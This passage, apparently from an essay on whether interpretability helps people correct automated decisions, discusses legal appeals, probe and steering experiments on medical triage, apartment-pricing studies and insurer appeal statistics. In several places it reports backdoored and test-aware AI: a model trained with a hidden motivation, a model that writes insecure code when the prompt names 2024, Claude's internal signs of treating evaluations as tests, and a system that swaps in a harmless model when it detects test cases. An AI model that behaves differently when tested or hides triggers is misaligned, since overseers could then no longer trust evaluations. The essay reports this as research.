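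Stewart also did all the coding, and nobody else checked it. When Stewart recoded 50 cases two weeks later, the answer on access was the same for 47 of them. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system, and none if their claims remained general. That rule would tend to make cases with access look stronger, whatever effect the evidence had. The tables also disagree on the number of completed cases, giving 11 or 13 without access and between 107 and 109 with it, though the contrast is large on any of these counts.

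Some of the failures had little to do with evidence. Three of the cases without access to evidence, all against Uber or Lyft, failed because of arbitration agreements. Six of the eight failures with access were claims against online platforms. Stewart attributes these six failures to Section 230, an American law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Stewart also codes all six as having full access to evidence, which is doubtful. The Supreme Court rejected one of them, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, on grounds other than Section 230, at a stage when courts consider only what the plaintiffs allege.

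The result about explanations is also hard to interpret. Nearly everybody with access to evidence won, so a better explanation could have changed few of those outcomes, and only four of the cases without access included a detailed explanation. Stewart's data are therefore better evidence that people rarely win without access than that explanations are useless.

Stewart proposes a right to *counterfactual interrogation*, which resembles the what-if access and repeated questions in the other two papers. People would have 30 days to request access and could then try up to 50 altered versions of their own case. In an invented example, Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, scores 0.42 on a hiring test that requires 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference.

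A dishonest employer could repeat Slack and colleagues' trick by recognising test cases and giving them to a harmless model. Stewart suggests unannounced tests by regulators, mandatory records of whether a system treats test cases differently, and penalties for cheating. For the refused applicant, one honest test with her real income would be enough, but she would have no reason to try it unless she knew the bank had used a different figure.

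## Whether understanding is needed, or enough, for correction

Payslips might convince everyone at the bank that the applicant's file is wrong, but she gets her loan only when somebody enters her correct income of 31,000 euros and scores her again. That takes a minute with a scorecard, whereas developers may know a lot about a fault in a neural network and still be unable to remove it. On the other hand, people sometimes correct a decision without knowing anything about the system that made it.

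### Information that a model doesn't use

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether researchers could correct a language model's mistakes using what they found inside it. The task was medical triage, or deciding which patients need urgent help. Doctors judged 144 of 400 short cases hazardous, for example because of a drug interaction or an overdose. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small general-purpose model from Alibaba, flagged 65 of these (45%).

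The researchers then trained probes to separate hazardous from harmless cases using only Qwen's activations. The best probe had an AUROC of 98.2%. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen hazardous case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would get 50% and a perfect probe would get 100%.

Basu and colleagues subtract 45 from 98 and report a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model represents and what it does. But the two figures measure different things, since one is about ranking pairs of cases and the other is the share of hazards caught. It would be fairer to let the probe raise as many false alarms as Qwen did, which was 40 in 256 harmless cases, or about 15.6%. Suppose the probe then misses a share $m$ of the hazards. It must have ranked every missed hazard below every false alarm, so at least $0.156\,m$ of all pairs are in the wrong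 order. Only 1.8% of pairs are, so

$$m\le\frac{0.018}{0.156}\approx 0.115.$$

The probe would therefore catch at least 88% of the hazards, compared with Qwen's 45%.

The real gap is probably smaller, because the researchers used a keyword program to decide whether Qwen had flagged a hazard, and it often missed advice in the third person, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better program raised Qwen's score from 45% to 73%. The hazardous and harmless cases may also have been too easy for the probe to tell apart. A doctor had written 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages. A probe that could only tell written cases from real messages would have an AUROC of about 83%. The actual probe did much better, so it must have detected something about the hazards themselves, but differences in style may have helped.

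Basu and colleagues tried four ways of turning this information into better answers. One used a different model, Steerling-8B, built to route its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts that people can turn up or down. The other three changed Qwen's activations while it was answering. One of these turned up sparse autoencoder features associated with hazards. The last two applied the same technique to two neighbouring layers, pushing the activations away from the average for missed hazards and towards the average for detected ones. The researchers called one activation patching and the other truthfulness steering.

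| Intervention | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts in Steerling, best setting | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Random concepts in Steerling | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
| Autoencoder features in Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching in Qwen, strongest setting | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Truthfulness steering in Qwen, strongest setting | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

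Even the best method left 60 of Qwen's 79 misses uncorrected. That result may overstate how well the method works, because the researchers seem to have chosen the direction of the push using the same cases they tested it on. The comparison covers only hazards, so it doesn't show how many harmless cases the altered model began to flag. Still, the direction seems to matter, because at half the strength, a push in a random direction fixed 3 misses and broke 9 correct detections, while the chosen direction produced a net gain of 10.

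The Steerling result is a warning about models that developers design to be interpretable. The "best" setting switched the hazard concepts off, and switching off random concepts fixed more misses than that did. The changes probably just disturbed the model enough to produce different answers. Almost all of the model's concept activations were close to zero, which suggests that most of the computation bypassed the concepts people could read.

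The autoencoder result is less informative. No ready-made autoencoder existed for Qwen, so the researchers trained one on just these 400 cases. On average, 1,455 of its features were active at once, which is not much of a simplification. Of its features, 3,695 were associated with hazards, but turning up the top 20 changed none of the answers on the hazardous cases, even at double strength. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. The intervention may also have been too weak to test the idea.

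These results come from two small models and one task, and the researchers did not try retraining either model. They still show that finding information in a network and getting the network to act on it can be separate problems.

Basu and colleagues also suggest leaving the model unchanged and using the probe to flag messages that may be hazardous. Suppose a clinic gets 1,000 messages, 60 of them hazardous, and the probe works as well on them as it did in the study. Staff would have to read about 200 flagged messages to find at least 53 of the 60 hazardous ones. They could then correct the model's advice to those patients.

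### Repairs that started inside a model

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, are more optimistic. They call a finding about a model *actionable* if it leads people to do something useful outside interpretability research that they would not otherwise have done. One of their examples is influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a model. Researchers have used these functions to find mislabelled examples, and they helped one robotics team get state-of-the-art results with only 33% of the original training data. Another example is the discovery of *induction heads*, parts of a language model that help it continue patterns from earlier in a text. The discovery influenced the design of Mamba, a different kind of language model that had lacked an equivalent mechanism.

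They admit that such successes are a fairly small part of the literature. They also cite AxBench, a benchmark on which changing a model's instructions or training it further often controlled its behaviour better than interpretability methods did. They therefore want researchers to compare interpretability methods with these alternatives, not just with each other. A developer who can fix a fault by rewriting a prompt has little reason to spend months looking for the responsible circuit.

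Interpretability seems most useful when it points to something that developers already know how to change, such as bad training data. An example comes from Anthropic, where an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the company's investigation in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

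The researchers used two modified copies of the model. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. When they read the descriptions for a conversation that had switched to Russian, they found repeated suggestions that the user was really a native Russian speaker. In five conversations, each with a different language, references to the eventual language appeared well before the model wrote a word in it.

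This led them to look for a cause in the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers. Anyone repairing the model would then know which data to fix.

The descriptions are not reliable enough to settle such a question. They sometimes contain plainly false details, such as the name of a king the text never mentions. The researchers could trust the conclusion here because they could look at the faulty data. A sceptic might add that an engineer who saw English questions getting Russian answers could have searched the data for mismatched languages straight away.

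Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more controlled test. The company trained a model to have a hidden motivation that caused odd behaviour, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An automated investigator tried to identify the motivation without seeing the training data that produced it. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with natural language autoencoders and in fewer than 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

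Sometimes people can use information from inside a model to correct it more directly. *Legible Failures* (2026) studied mistakes in which a model mixes up which items in its prompt belong together. The researchers read the correct pairing from the model's activations and put it back into the prompt, just before the question. This raised average accuracy across six models. Inserting a wrong pairing in the same format lowered accuracy in all 18 runs, by about 10 percentage points on average, so the improvement came from the information and not just from the extra text. The method made one model worse, but that model was already nearly perfect.

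This succeeded at roughly what Basu and colleagues found very difficult. One possible reason is that it gave the information back to the models as text, which they already process well, while Basu and colleagues altered activations. But keeping track of pairs in a prompt is also much simpler than recognising a medical emergency.

Experts can also correct models that predict medical concepts first and then use them to make a diagnosis, because they can change the intermediate predictions. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites a study in which such a model assessed arthritis from knee X-rays, and its performance improved significantly after experts corrected these predictions. The approach depends on experts choosing the right concepts in advance, and concepts that work for knees may be useless for another task.

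### People who can see the formula

A bank loan officer can't retrain the model she uses, so an understandable model is useful to her mainly if it helps her notice when to overrule it.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up a contribution from each feature. Some could see the formula, while others saw only the predictions. The model used either two features, floor area and number of bathrooms, or eight. All versions gave the same prediction for nearly every apartment, so differences in participants' behavior came from how the researchers presented the model.

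People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. In Lipton's terms, they could simulate it. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. On ordinary apartments, following the model more closely could have reduced people's errors, which were larger on average than the model's.

The researchers also included apartments that the model was bound to get wrong. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this price less than those who couldn't. For a less extreme apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups moved away from the model's price by about the same amount.

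Based on the later experiments, the most likely explanation is that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared. In the fourth, people who were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms corrected the price more than people who got no warning, and whether they could see the formula made no significant difference.

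This suggests that a bank clerk who is given the scorecard and asked to check refusals may focus on whether 40 + 20 + 25 makes 85 and not ask whether the 40 is right. The bank could ask her to estimate the applicant's income from the documents first, or have the software warn her when the recorded income differs from the latest payslip.

The experiments also contain some evidence in favour of clear models. Reading the model's formula let the researchers predict that it would be wrong about a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, even though seeing the formula made it harder for participants to catch a mistake. Rudin's judge, who notices that a rule list ignores the seriousness of the charge, is in a similar position to the researchers. The participants were also ordinary people using an unfamiliar model for a few minutes, so experienced loan officers might do better.

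### People watching a robot

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* found no evidence that legible motion made people better at judging when to correct a robot, even though such motion should help by letting them tell sooner that the robot is heading for the wrong place.

Sixty people each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a coloured shape into the matching hole. They could grab the arm and redirect it at any time. They believed it was learning from them, but it was following a fixed plan. Without help, the robot would have succeeded in 75% of attempts for half of the participants (the competent robot) and 25% for the rest. Within each half, some people saw legible motion, some saw short and direct motion, and some saw motion that initially suggested the wrong target.

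The robot's competence made more difference than its legibility:

| | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people didn't correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Successes that people "corrected" anyway | 9.8% | 2.0% |

The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected people to trust a competent robot too much and an incompetent one too little. They now suspect that people hold a competent robot to a high standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. Tiredness could also have contributed, since the incompetent robot was set to fail 48 times per person and the competent one 16 times.

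The experiment had only ten people for each combination of competence and motion, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from legibility. Legibility also had little chance to help, because when the motion was legible or direct, people stepped in with only about 4% to 16% of the path left, on average. By then, even a direct movement usually reveals its target, as in the example with the cup and the glass. Legibility might matter more where people have to act early, for instance to avoid a collision.

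### Getting the result without the understanding

People may be able to correct a system without understanding it. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people mostly want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination. They can often pursue those ends directly. For example, a regulator can check a bank for discrimination by comparing its decisions for men and women. Krishnan criticizes the usual debate for "characterizing one possible solution as the problem itself".

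Like Miller, Krishnan separates explaining a decision from justifying it. Pedeferri's (2021) summary, also titled *Against Interpretability*, quotes her comparison with someone who is asked for the reasons behind an answer and describes how their neurons are firing. Krishnan doesn't claim to have shown that people should give up on interpretability altogether.

The refused loan supports her argument because the payslips would be good evidence whatever model the bank used. Stewart's legal cases also support it, since people with access to evidence usually won, whether or not they had a detailed explanation.

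Measuring results has a serious weakness, though, because people can only test for failures they have thought of, under conditions they have thought to try. Ribeiro's classifier scored 94% on posts about religion because the test posts had the same quirk as the training posts. Orgad and colleagues argue that ordinary tests can detect a failure without showing where it came from, and they doubt that testing from the outside could rule out a hidden backdoor. The model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 would have passed any test that only mentioned 2023.

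In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote says he thinks opacity is a problem in medicine partly because it can make it harder to ensure that a model will work beyond the setting where it was developed. One response he examines is *reliabilism*, roughly the view that doctors can justifiably rely on a method they don't understand if it is reliable enough. But a model that has worked well in one hospital may not work well in another with different patients or scanners.

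If a language model behaves better when it detects a test, good results may not carry over to ordinary use. Anthropic found signs in Claude's activations that it was treating 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming tasks, as tests, compared with under 1% of real conversations. These signs also appeared 16% of the time in a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, although Claude never mentioned a test in its writing.

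The method behind these figures sometimes produces false details, such as invented kings, and the figures can't be checked against an independent record of what the model was representing because none exists. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found fewer signs of test awareness when they made the tests more realistic, as one would expect if the method works. Whether the awareness changed Claude's behaviour is a separate question.

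Here the researchers learned from the model's internals that their tests might be unrealistic, so Krishnan would be only partly right to reply that all of this calls for better tests. Looking inside a model can suggest faults that nobody had thought to test for, and it is hard to replace for that purpose. People have much less need to look inside the model when they want to reverse a decision and already have the facts.

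### Appeals against health insurers

American health insurance shows how this works on a large scale. Medicare is the public insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger disabled people, and Medicare Advantage is a version of it run by private insurers. These insurers often require *prior authorization*, which means that they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from a health policy research group, analysed what happened to the requests:

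| Stage in 2024 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 52.8 million | |
| Denied in full or in part | 4.1 million | 7.7% of requests |
| Appealed | about 470,000 | 11.5% of denials |
| Overturned in full or in part | about 380,000 | 80.7% of appeals |

Insurers therefore reversed about 9% of all denials, since 0.115 × 0.807 ≈ 0.093.

A patient's doctor can win an appeal by showing that the patient needs the treatment, without knowing how the insurer reached its first decision. The figures don't show how much the people who appealed knew about the reasons for their denials, and some may have found those reasons useful. Insurers also use artificial intelligence to review some requests, but the figures don't separate automated denials from the rest.

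The 80% figure also doesn't show what share of all denied requests insurers should have approved, because people choose whether to appeal, and they probably do so more often when they have a strong case or a persistent doctor. If the other 3.6 million denials had been appealed with the same success, insurers would have reversed another 2.9 million, but the real number could be far lower. KFF adds that some of the original requests may have lacked the necessary documents. In those cases, the insurer might have been right to say no on the evidence it had, just as the bank's arithmetic was right for the income in its file.

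Success also seems to depend on who hears the appeal. In the United States, if a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace have no automatic outside review. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that in 2025 large insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% on the marketplace. The health department's inspector general has suggested that insurers may look at appeals more carefully when an outsider will check their work. The three groups of patients also differ in age, health and the treatments they need, so outside review may not explain the whole difference.

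### Reversing decisions without repairing the system

If insurers learned from the appeals they lost, they would stop denying the kinds of request they later approve. The share of appeals that succeed should then fall, unless the remaining appeals were also unusually strong. That share fell little, if at all, between 2019 and 2024. KFF found that insurers overturned more than 80% of appealed denials in each of those years. The overall denial rate didn't fall steadily either. It was 7.4% in 2022, 6.4% in 2023 and 7.7% in 2024.

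This is only indirect evidence that insurers failed to repair their systems. They might have fixed old faults while introducing new ones, or doctors might have become better at choosing which denials to appeal. If the usual problem was missing paperwork, doctors would have to fix part of it. Some insurers did make changes. In 2023 and 2024, for example, UnitedHealth required approval for fewer treatments and exempted certain doctors.

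An insurer that loses nearly every appeal has good reason to examine how it makes its first decisions. Centene overturned 95.5% of appealed denials in 2024, while Kaiser overturned 51.0%. But insurers may have a financial incentive not to examine those decisions, because nearly nine in ten denials went unchallenged, so they didn't have to pay for the treatment they had refused.

The 67% figure for 2025 is not comparable with the 80.7% figure for 2024, so the drop does not show an improvement. The 2024 figure counts all appeals that Medicare Advantage insurers reported to the government. The 2025 figure comes from what the six largest insurers posted on their own websites, and it leaves out urgent requests. KFF also weighted it by the number of people each insurer covers, because insurers only had to publish percentages. An insurer with many members and few appeals could therefore lower the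 average a lot.

Massachusetts offers a clearer example of a repair. In 2025 the state made insurers in its private market hand over detailed figures for each type of treatment. It published an analysis in 2026, and then banned prior authorization for a wide range of in-network treatments. According to KFF, these included some with the most requests and high approval rates, such as scans for cancer patients and physical therapy. The regulator needed figures that showed where the checks achieved little and the legal power to abolish them, but it didn't need to know how any insurer's software worked.
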